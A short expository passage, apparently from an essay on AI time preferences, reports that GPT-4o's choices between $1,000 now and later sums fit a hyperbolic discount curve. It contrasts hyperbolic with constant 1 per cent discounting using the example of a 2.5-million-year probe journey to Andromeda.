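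The same problem applies to patience. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and other sums up to five years later. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward loses value more slowly as the delay grows. If the curve starts at 1 per cent a year, a delay of t years divides the value by 1 + 0.01t, so a trip of 2.5 million years to the Andromeda galaxy would divide the value of arriving by about 25,000. With the constant 1 per cent discount described earlier, the divisor had nearly 11,000 digits. An AI with the hyperbolic discount might therefore send a probe to Andromeda when one with the constant discount never would, even though their valuations of a reward five years away would differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.
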